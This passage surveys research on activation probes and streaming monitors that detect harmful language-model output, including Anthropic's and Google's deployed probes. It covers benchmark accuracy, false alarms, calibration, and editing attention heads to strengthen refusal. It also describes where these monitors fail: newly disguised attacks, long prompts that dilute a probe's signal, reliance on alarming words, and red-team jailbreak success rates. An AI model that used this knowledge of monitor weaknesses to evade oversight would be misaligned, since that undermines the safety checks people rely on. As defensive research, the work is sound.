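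An experiment with Kelp shows how much the labelling problem matters. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a version with the risk state but without the assumption about order. On responses to the WildGuard prompts, a public set of harmful and harmless requests, its F1 score was 0.84 when they used only the last token's score, but 0.51 when a high score at any token counted as a flag. With the full training method, the two figures were 0.85 and 0.83. When they used this method on a simpler probe without the risk state, its any-token F1 score fell from 0.50 to 0.41.

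Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, avoid token-level training. They start with Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a language model that Alibaba had already trained to judge complete texts, and use a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into features. For each feature $j$ they record its highest value anywhere in a text and compare unsafe with safe texts:

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

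For example, a feature scores 1 if its peak averages 3 in unsafe texts and 1 in safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The monitor typically keeps the 32 features with the highest scores. At each token, it multiplies each feature's current value by that feature's $s_j$ and adds the results to get a risk score. The method needs no token labels, but it depends on a trained guard, a trained autoencoder and a set of texts labelled as safe or unsafe, although Fang and colleagues call it training-free.

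*AERIC* (2026) changes the label so that the monitor learns to predict harm shortly before it starts. If the onset is at token $o$, the label at token $t$ is positive only when

$$0 \le o - t \le H$$

for a chosen horizon $H$. With an onset at token 120 and a horizon of 20, tokens 100 to 120 are positive examples. Token 60 isn't, although the response later turns harmful. The onsets come from FineHarm.

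AERIC aims at implicit harm, such as an answer that stays polite while encouraging someone to hurt themselves. Distressing language isn't necessarily unsafe there, so the monitor combines its forecast $f_t$ with two other linear scores:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t$$

The score $c_t$ is high when the answer looks supportive or calming, and a higher $c_t$ lowers the estimated risk. The score $r_t$ measures how far the activation has moved from the prompt's activations in an unsafe direction. The monitor learns this direction from safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. A running average, $m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$, smooths the resulting score $g_t$.

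### Whose activations the monitors read

Only Kelp and AERIC read the activations of the model that writes the response. The Streaming Content Monitor is a separate language model that reads the text, although some later papers describe it as a probe. NExT-Guard reads the activations of a separate guard model.

| Monitor | What it reads | Training data | Accuracy | When it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
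| Streaming Content Monitor | Text, through a separate Qwen2.5-7B | FineHarm, with token labels | Average F1 for harmful and harmless responses of 97.5% on FineHarm | After 18% of the response on average |
| Kelp | Qwen3-8B's own activations | Qwen3-8B's responses, one label each | F1 of 83.3% on WildGuard and 92.5% on S-Eval | F1 counts a flag at any token |
| NExT-Guard | Activations of a separate 8B guard | Texts labelled safe or unsafe | Average F1 of 84.3% on three sets of responses | Around the human-marked onset |
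| AERIC | One layer of Qwen3-8B's own activations | FineHarm and paired dialogue answers | AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety and 0.858 on Harmful Advice | By token 8 for 57.5% of direct harmful requests |

AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the monitors.

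Reading the writing model's own activations adds little delay because the model has already computed them. Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token to Qwen3-8B's generation time, an increase of 1.9 per cent. AERIC added 2.3 per cent, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate model built for streaming, added 79.4 per cent. However, Li, Sheng and colleagues note that a company can use a separate monitor even when it reaches the writing model only through another firm's service and cannot access the model's activations.

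A monitor that reads activations may also need retraining for each new model. Kelp worked nearly as well on Qwen3-8B when the researchers trained it on responses written by the related Qwen3-14B, but noticeably worse when they used responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mixing responses from several other models reduced the difference.

### Accuracy and timing

Fang and colleagues ran three of the monitors on the same response benchmarks. NExT-Guard had an average F1 of 84.3, the Streaming Content Monitor 74.5 and Kelp 73.2. Nearly all of NExT-Guard's lead comes from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the other two scored 59.8 and 54.0. It did slightly worse than both on BeaverTails and slightly better on Aegis 2.0. The comparison may also be unfair to Kelp, which is designed to read a model's activations while the model writes its own response, not to judge text from a fixed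 collection. The Streaming Content Monitor's fall from 97.5 on FineHarm suggests that part of its original accuracy was specific to that dataset.

The same study provides the best direct evidence on timing. Human annotators marked the first unsafe token in each of 300 responses, and Fang and colleagues compared these positions with the points where each monitor flagged the responses. The distribution of NExT-Guard's flags was similar to that of the annotators' marks. The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream tended to flag responses before any unsafe content had appeared.

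Fang and colleagues treat those early flags as premature and blame overfitting to keywords. But they chose responses whose unsafe passages were easy to locate, so a flag before the onset in this sample was also a correct warning with a positive lead time. Whether such flags are good warnings depends on how often the same monitor flags harmless responses that begin similarly, which can't be measured from the 300 responses. Some false alarms seem likely, since *FreoStream* (2026) argues that streaming monitors tend to block sensitive but harmless text because they don't have access to what follows. NExT-Guard has a lead time of about zero relative to the onset, but similar overall distributions don't guarantee that its flags were well timed in each response.

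The Streaming Content Monitor caught about half of the harmful responses within their first 10 per cent and more than 80 per cent within their first 30 per cent, probably because it could detect early that the model was complying with a harmful prompt. In FineHarm, almost all the harmful responses answer harmful prompts, and many of the harmless responses to such prompts are probably refusals. A prompt about weapons followed by "Sure, here are" is therefore a strong sign of harm long before the instructions appear. Detecting compliance early is useful in a chat product, but it would do little to catch an answer that starts responsibly and becomes harmful later.

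On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, *AERIC* flagged 57.5 per cent of Qwen3-8B's answers by token 8 and 64.4 per cent by token 64. Nearly nine in ten of its flags came within the first eight tokens, when an answer can hardly contain anything usable, so the signal probably comes largely from the prompt or the opening words. On average, the flags would have withheld 32.5 of up to 64 tokens, but this count includes refusals as well as answers that complied with the request. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B flagged only 10.6 per cent of the answers, though it may have been correct not to flag some of the others. It also used its default threshold, while AERIC's developers had allowed their monitor to flag up to 10 per cent of the safe texts in their calibration data.

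AERIC's accuracy on implicit harm doesn't show that it anticipates harm either, because the developers computed those AUROC figures from the score at the end of each text. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B scored slightly lower than AERIC, with 0.683 on DiaSafety and 0.822 on Harmful Advice, and the confidence intervals overlap. On Harmful Advice, AERIC's forecast score alone reached only 0.687, and most of the improvement came from adding the score for supportive answers, so the monitor seems to have gained more from recognising appropriate help than from forecasting harm.

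Li, Wu and colleagues evaluated Kelp by measuring how often harmful content remained after the monitor had acted. The share of harmful responses from the model fell from 16.5 to 2.0 per cent, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, hardly changed (7.66 against 7.74). However, they replaced each entire flagged response with a refusal, so a flag on the final token counted as complete protection, even though a user reading the response as it appeared would already have seen nearly all of it.

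### Anthropic's probe

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, uses a simpler probe than most of these research monitors. Its training method solves the labelling problem without token labels or assumptions about where harm occurs.

At each token, the software joins the activations from all layers of the writing model into one long vector. A linear probe turns this into a logit $z_t$, the weighted sum before it becomes a probability. During training, the probe averages the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

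$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

With this averaging, a single odd token has little effect. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 10, the average is still about −2.2. The averaging also delays detection. If the logits jump from −3 to 2 when the harm begins, the average becomes positive only at the tenth harmful token. When the system runs, it uses a running average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

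Cunningham and colleagues then weight each token's loss by how harmful the probe considers the text at that point:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}, \qquad L = \sum_t w_t\, L_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big)$$

$L_{\text{BCE}}$ is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no label, $y$ is the label of the whole exchange (the prompt and the response), and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest logits dominate. Suppose an exchange has smoothed logits of −3, −2 and 2 at three positions, and $\tau$ is 1:

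| Smoothed logit | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.007 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.018 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Weighted total | | 0.18 | 2.08 |
| Plain average | | 1.77 | 0.77 |

If the exchange is harmful, a plain average would heavily penalise the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. The weighted loss gives those tokens little weight, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score and still recognise the harm when it appears. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss penalises a single confident false alarm much more than a plain average would. This suits streaming, where one flag can block the rest of the response.

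Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using another classifier's labels for whole exchanges. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to obtain dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the threshold so that the probe refused only 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded, which was better than the result for a small separate classifier and almost as good as that for a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving out either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse, and leaving out both made it worse still. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The low refusal rate on WildChat may not reflect this, because most of those conversations have nothing to do with science.

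Using fewer layers consistently raised the attack success rate. Because the probe is linear, this is clearer evidence for combining layers than SIREN's results, since SIREN's final classifier is nonlinear. *PGuard* (2026), a monitor for models that handle both images and text, adjusts each layer's weight at every token.

These tests don't measure lead time, because a flag at any point in the response counted as a successful defence. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that counting flags this way may understate the attack success rate.

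### The probe and the second classifier

The complete system, which Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5, has two stages. The probe checks every exchange as the model writes. If its score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the prompt and the response so far. The final score combines both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

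For example, a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −3 give −0.25, so the classifier can overrule a moderately confident probe.

In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second classifier, and the combined score would have led to refusals in 0.05 per cent of all traffic, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. The probe can use a low threshold because a false alarm usually leads only to an extra check, but the low refusal rate depends on the second classifier.

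The probe's clearest benefit is reduced computation. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the previous system used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. A two-stage system without the probe needed 27.8 per cent as much computation as that version, and the system with the probe needed 3.5 per cent. The probe did not lower the refusal rate, which was 0.05 per cent of production traffic with the probe and 0.036 per cent for the two-stage system without it. The paper also compares the 0.05 per cent rate with 0.38 per cent for an earlier Anthropic system, but the paper's own version of that system refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of that improvement came before the probe.

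The probe also seems to make the system harder to defeat. In the test on 7,000 exchanges, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores also agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which suggests that the probe uses information the classifiers miss. The researchers chose the best mixture using the test data, which could exaggerate the benefit, but an equal mixture did almost as well.

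Anthropic then paid people to attack the complete system. In about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that obtained answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. That is 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous system, but one case is too few for a precise rate. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if discoveries were independent, they would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but weaker evidence that it is four times harder to defeat than its predecessor. Because the test covered the complete system, it doesn't show how well the probe would have worked alone.

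### Probes for cyber misuse

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it added probes that monitor the model's activations as it writes to detect harmful responses about cybersecurity, according to SC Media. The company said the model had found more than 500 previously unknown software vulnerabilities (Fortune, 2026), an ability that could also help attackers. Cyber Security News reported that Anthropic had added six probes and might also block malicious traffic in real time.

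Anthropic kept this approach for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the cyber chapter in that model's system card (the safety report published with a model), describes probes for three categories of use. Prohibited use, such as developing a computer worm, has almost no legitimate purpose. High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, has some legitimate purposes but could cause serious damage. The third is other dual use.

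These categories show why a flag cannot always lead to a block. A security engineer testing a company's own software and a criminal planning to break into it may ask for the same exploit and get the same answer, so the activations may not distinguish the two people. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the probes and also restricted access to partners it had vetted.

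## Whether a monitor detects harm or something that accompanies it

Most of the monitors described so far did well in tests that their own developers designed. A high score shows that a probe can separate the harmful texts in the test data from the harmless ones, but the two groups may differ in other ways too. If every harmful example is a command and every harmless one is a question, a probe can score 100 per cent by detecting commands. Holding back some examples for testing doesn't reveal the problem, because the held-back examples follow the same pattern.

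### Probes that fail on unfamiliar datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes for harmful prompts have this weakness. For Gemma-3-4b-it, they trained the probe, a standard classifier, on the last token's activations at the last layer, using harmful questions from BeaverTails and harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection. The probe correctly classified 99.6 per cent of new prompts from these two sources, but it caught only 29.5 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 34.2 per cent of those in AdvBench, two collections it was not trained on. Probes trained the same way on six other models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, caught between 10.5 and 30.5 per cent of HarmBench.

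The Gemma probe flagged 15.4 per cent of Dolly, an unfamiliar collection of harmless instructions, and only about twice that share of HarmBench's harmful requests. A threshold that was too high for the new data could explain the low detection rate on HarmBench, but not the false alarms on Dolly. After training on a different set of harmful questions, the probe flagged 9.4 per cent of Dolly and 7.5 per cent of HarmBench, which is slightly worse than flagging prompts at random.

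To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases, on the same datasets. Most of these scored above 95 per cent on familiar data, so vocabulary is enough to sort the datasets, though the probes may still use something else. For a different property, the capabilities that a request calls for, *Structured but Silent* (2026) found that probes could do better than classifiers that used only the text. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for three text-only classifiers.

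In a second, more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these rewrites as harmless. Across three models and four datasets, the probes flagged between 63 and 92 per cent of them as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless rewrites in a different style, the probes classified most of them as harmless. The Gemma probe correctly classified 24.4 per cent of the AdvBench rewrites before rephrasing and 82.7 per cent after. Probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts with alarming words.

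The probes therefore depended heavily on phrasing and alarming words, and changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't fix this. Activations might still support a better probe. Each of these probes had learned from one harmful and one harmless source, with at most 500 prompts from each. The harmless source contained few prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so nothing in the training data would teach a probe to ignore phrasing. Some of the rewrites were also odd, because the researchers had asked for replacements that sounded or looked like the original words.

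When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a request was harmful, the models recognised at least 96.5 per cent of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench as harmful. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. A model may instead make this judgement fully only when asked, which would leave less for an ordinary probe to detect.

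### Broader training data and a different place to read

A probe trained on many datasets can still do worse on one it hasn't seen. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in content an AI agent will read) and ordinary text. Fomin trained a linear probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary testing and 0.912 with this method. In three other models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

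Broader training seems to help, but more on some benchmarks than on others. Fomin's probe caught 90.8 per cent of AdvBench without training on it, while Wang and colleagues' BeaverTails probe on the same model caught 41.7 per cent. On HarmBench, the two probes caught 42.8 and 29.0 per cent. Detection also depends on which token the probe reads. Reading the last template token instead of the last token of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench to 65 per cent, but lowered it from 71 to 29 per cent on emails with planted instructions.

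One likely obstacle is that most of these datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can predict the label by identifying the dataset. A classifier could identify the dataset from the activations 89 per cent of the time. When Fomin removed the directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points, which suggests that these directions also carry some information about harm. None of seven standard remedies improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

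In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input. They applied the probe to the model's activations at the end of the instruction, then discarded the instruction so that it couldn't affect the response. Across three models, the probe's average AUROC rose by up to about 4 points on datasets left out of training. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC on HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Asking the model to choose between the labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain came mostly from the request to classify. David and Fomin don't claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

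### Matched harmless examples

A developer can also remove misleading patterns from the training data. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that read an agent's activations to detect planted instructions. In the usual test for these probes, a classifier that used only position in the conversation and text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

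Each attack had three kinds of harmless control. The first was the same moment in a conversation without the planted text, the second contained a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, and the third contained a harmless instruction to a human reader. Across six models, probes with ordinary training flagged a median of 80, 98 and 90 per cent of these controls, respectively. Adding the first two kinds to the training data, along with more ordinary conversations and attacks without special formatting, reduced the figures to 17, 11 and 33 per cent. The improvement therefore extended to the third kind, which the probes had not trained on.

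In applications they hadn't been trained on, the probes still raised few false alarms, but the share of unformatted attacks they flagged at the default threshold fell from 95 to 58 per cent. This was partly because scores were lower overall in those applications, so a lower threshold would recover some of the loss.

Harmless controls have to closely match the harmful examples. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a probe for malicious banners on the screens of computer-use agents, using harmless banners of the same size, colour, font, position and approximate length as controls. The probe distinguished screens with harmless banners from clean screens with an AUROC of 0.993, but its AUROC for distinguishing malicious banners from harmless ones was only 0.718. This means it was mostly detecting the presence of a banner, at least on the 20 pairs of screens in that test.

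### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Defenders and attackers ask similar questions, so the training data included harmless security requests that resemble attacks. The researchers then tested the probes on multi-turn conversations, and on very long prompts and disguised attacks, which were both missing from the standard training data.

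Long prompts caused the worst failures. A basic linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short harmful request surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code hardly changes the result. An attention probe learns which tokens matter and takes a weighted average. With one set of weights, where $v_j$ is the harm score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its relevance, the result is

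$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

If a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens with a relevance of 6, and every other token has a relevance of 0, each harmful token counts about 403 times as much as an ordinary one. The harmful tokens get 98 per cent of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 4 per cent in a prompt of 900,000.

Using the highest token score avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt is also more likely to contain a token with a misleadingly high score. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 44 per cent of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues prefer a compromise, which computes the weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A harmful passage then has to stand out only from the tokens around it, and a single odd token has less effect.

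| Method | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Multi-turn attacks missed (%) | Known jailbreaks missed (%) | Newly disguised attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
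| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The window design nearly solved the problem of long prompts without training on them, which would have made training about 22 times as expensive. It didn't solve the other problems, and the probe missed more than two-fifths of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had newly disguised and about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, although its training data included such conversations.

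The probe flagged 6.7 per cent of short harmless security requests, so it was not just detecting the subject of cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1 per cent of the same requests.

Kramár and colleagues report a weighted error of 2.50 per cent for a variant of their probe, against 2.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they say in one place that this variant beat every language model they tested. The uncertainty is large enough that the order may not mean much. The probe's clear advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. They also combined the probe with Flash, using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the other 8 per cent of prompts to Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainty intervals again overlapped.

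Google has since deployed probes for cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this work. The published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic, and cover only prompts, whereas Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ monitor the response as well.

### Rare harm and repeated tests

Even a probe that has learned harmfulness can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare, as in the earlier example with a million messages. If a share $b$ of exchanges is harmful, and a monitor catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of its flags that are correct is

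$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful exchanges with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. In a million exchanges it raises 95 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about 9 per cent of its flags are correct. Catching every harmful exchange would barely change that share. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,500.

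A second classifier can make such a monitor usable. If it confirms 90 per cent of the correct flags and clears 99 per cent of the false ones, about 86 correct flags and 10 false ones remain. This calculation assumes that the second classifier is as accurate on the harmless texts the first one wrongly flagged as it is on other harmless texts. That assumption won't hold if the same alarming words cause errors in both.

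For a streaming monitor, false alarms also add up over a response. If each of $n$ independent tests has a chance $p$ of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 in 100,000 and a response has 1,000 tokens, this comes to about 1 per cent. That is ten times the rate in the previous example, and fewer than 1 in 100 flags would then be correct.

Real tests aren't independent, though. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a developer who doesn't know how the errors are related can only say that the false-alarm rate for a whole response is between $p$ and $np$. Here that range is 0.001 to 1 per cent. More data on individual tokens won't narrow it, so the developer has to measure false alarms on complete responses.

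### From a ranking score to an alarm

Papers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks harmful cases above harmless ones. An operator must also choose a threshold before knowing which new cases are harmful. Suppose every harmful case scores higher than 92 per cent of harmless cases but lower than the other 8 per cent. The AUROC is high, at 0.92, but any threshold that flags only 5 per cent of harmless cases will miss every harmful one.

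Gao found a result much like this using AgentDojo, a simulated set of applications for testing agents. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a planted instruction, and probes predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The agent tried each case ten times. One probe ranked the individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. Gao then used separate cases to set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 per cent of cases, counting a case if any of its safe attempts raised an alarm. At that threshold, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once, and the experiment's main probe detected two. At a looser threshold, meant to allow false alarms in 10 per cent of cases, the main probe raised them in 18.7 per cent.

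This is one small test with one agent and one type of attack, and it included 38 unsafe cases rather than the 40 Gao had planned. Allowing ten attempts per case also makes false alarms more likely than allowing one, so it needs a stricter threshold. Activations clearly helped in two other tests. Adding them to a text-based monitor raised detection of high-stakes messages from 38 to 64 per cent at a threshold designed for 5 per cent false alarms. In the other test, which involved predicting refusals, adding them raised detection from 61 to 72 per cent.

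Gao therefore argues that a good ranking score doesn't validate an alarm policy. Before testing, a developer should specify what the monitor predicts, when it reads the activations, and what information a text-based competitor would have at that moment. The developer should also specify which competitor to beat, which examples count as separate cases, what counts as one alarm, how to set the threshold, and how serious each kind of error is.

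The amount of calibration data limits what anyone can claim. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases. The chance that the true false-positive rate is still above a target $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95 per cent confident, this must be no more than 0.05:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For a target of 5 per cent, $m$ must be at least 59. One of Gao's tests had only 23 suitable cases, so no threshold qualified and the monitor raised no alarms, which made its false-positive rate of zero meaningless.

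### A validation protocol

The following checks would test a monitor for each of these failures before a developer relies on it.

1. Hold out whole sources. Train on all the datasets but one, test on that one, and repeat for each dataset, reporting the worst results as well as the average. As a control, shuffle the labels within each source and train a second probe, which can learn only which sources contain more harm. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a similar control for position in a chain of reasoning. The control requires sources that contain both harmful and harmless texts, because shuffling identical labels changes nothing.

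2. Match the harmful examples with harmless controls of the same topic, phrasing, length and format. For a monitor that reads responses, these should include refusals and safety advice about dangerous subjects. Keep at least one type of control out of training, as Kale and Vishwanath did with instructions to human readers.

3. Calibrate on whole responses. Run the monitor over complete harmless responses from the kind of traffic it will face, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold from those scores. A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, requires at least 2,995 independent responses. Then check each product and type of user separately. In Gao's AgentDojo test, all the correct alarms at the stricter threshold came from one of the four applications.

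4. Measure lead time at that same threshold. Have people mark where the text first becomes usable for harm in new responses, and count late flags separately from timely ones. If the developer lowers the threshold to get earlier warnings, the false-alarm rate needs measuring again.

5. Test against people who know about the monitor and adapt to it, since an attacker can craft inputs that make a model's activations look harmless. A fixed collection of old attacks is a poor substitute. The window probe in Kramár and colleagues' study missed 2.4 per cent of known jailbreaks but 42.5 per cent of newly disguised attacks.

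## Changing attention heads to reduce harmful output

Once a monitor has passed these checks, developers can use its flag to stop a response, or to trigger a change inside the model to make the rest of the response safer. They can also change the model permanently, without a monitor. Either kind of change can target individual attention heads, since some heads help a model refuse and others seem to make it more likely to comply or to use toxic language.

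### Scaling, removing and shifting a head's output

A head adds $W^O z$ to the residual stream $r$. The simplest intervention multiplies that addition by a number $\alpha$, which changes the stream to

$$r' = r + (\alpha - 1)\,W^O z$$

An $\alpha$ of 2 doubles the head's output, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses its sign. If a head normally contributes 0.4 along the refusal direction, it contributes 0.8 after doubling, nothing after removal, and −0.4 after reversal. Reversing a head therefore changes the stream twice as much as removing it.

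A shift instead adds a fixed vector $v$ to the head's output, so the head writes $W^O(z + v)$. If an adversarial prompt reduces the head's contribution from 0.4 to 0.02, doubling it adds only 0.02, while a shift adds the same amount as on any other prompt. The shift therefore also changes the head's output on harmless prompts, such as a request for a cake recipe, whereas scaling has little effect on prompts where the head is barely active.

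To make the scaling permanent, a developer multiplies the head's part of the output matrix by $\alpha$ and saves the result. The edited model runs on ordinary software without extra computation. Anyone who downloads it gets the edit, although they could undo it by dividing that part by $\alpha$. The disadvantage is that the edit affects every prompt.

A gated intervention applies the change only when a monitor's signal passes a threshold. Suppose a permanent edit raises over-refusal on a set of harmless prompts from 30 to 45 per cent, and a monitor flags 10 per cent of those prompts. With the gate, over-refusal can rise by at most 10 points, because the other prompts go to the unmodified model. It would rise by 1.5 points if the edit affected flagged and unflagged prompts equally, but the monitor probably flags many of the same harmless prompts that the edit causes the model to refuse.

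Gating the edit behind a monitor also reduces its benefit. If the edit stops half of all successful attacks and the monitor catches 80 per cent of them, the combination would stop about 40 per cent, assuming the two kinds of failure are independent. When the monitor flags a response partway through, the edit cannot change the earlier tokens. Software normally keeps their keys and values in memory, so the modified heads still read what the unmodified model computed. The main experiments on heads apply the edit to every prompt, so they show its full side effects but not how much a gate would reduce them.

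### Choosing heads with a probe

The practice of choosing heads by probe accuracy comes from work on truthfulness. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a linear probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. They kept the heads whose probes did best on held-out examples and shifted the output of those heads while the model wrote:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

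Here $\theta$ is a direction of length one that points from false answers towards true ones, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along $\theta$. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the chosen strength $\alpha$ is 5, the output moves by 1.0. Multiplying by $\sigma$ makes the shift comparable across heads whose outputs vary by different amounts.

For Alpaca, an early instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA, the method raised the truthfulness score on a benchmark of common misconceptions from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Stronger shifts made the answers less helpful.

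This showed that changing some heads could alter a model's behaviour without retraining. It did not show that probe accuracy is the best way to choose heads, because a head can carry information that later layers never use. Most of the later experiments choose heads based on what each head writes to the residual stream.

### Strengthening the heads that support refusal

Chu and colleagues doubled the output of the top 3 per cent of detection heads and the top 3 per cent of refusal heads in six chat models. They also multiplied the output of the top 1 per cent of safety neurons by 1.5. They then measured safety rates with Llama Guard on harmful requests that carried adversarial suffixes, and under a stronger attack that trains a language model to write jailbreaks. These are the averages over the six models:

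| Components strengthened | Safety rate, suffix attack (%) | Safety rate, stronger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 9.0 |
| Detection heads | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| Refusal heads | 64.0 | 28.7 |
| Safety neurons | 72.2 | 34.3 |
| Detection and refusal heads | 75.2 | 50.2 |
| All three | 85.5 | 56.2 |

Strengthening either group of heads helped on average, and strengthening both helped more. But against the suffix attack, strengthening the neurons helped more than strengthening either group of heads. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, strengthening the neurons alone gave a safety rate of 88 per cent, and strengthening all the heads as well raised it only to 89 per cent.

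Using more components did not always improve safety. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the two groups of heads together raised the safety rate under the stronger attack from 14 to 89 per cent, but adding the neurons lowered it to 27 per cent. Adding the neurons also made that model answer some plain harmful requests that it had always refused before. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the safety rate under the stronger attack was 50 per cent with the detection heads alone and 29 per cent with all three components.

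For the permanent edit, Chu and colleagues used the combination that had worked best in each model. They chose it using the same attacks they tested it on, so the results on those attacks somewhat overstate the edit's benefit. They also report no test of scaling random heads. Removing random heads had little effect in their earlier experiment, but doubling them might disturb a model in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on having found the right heads.

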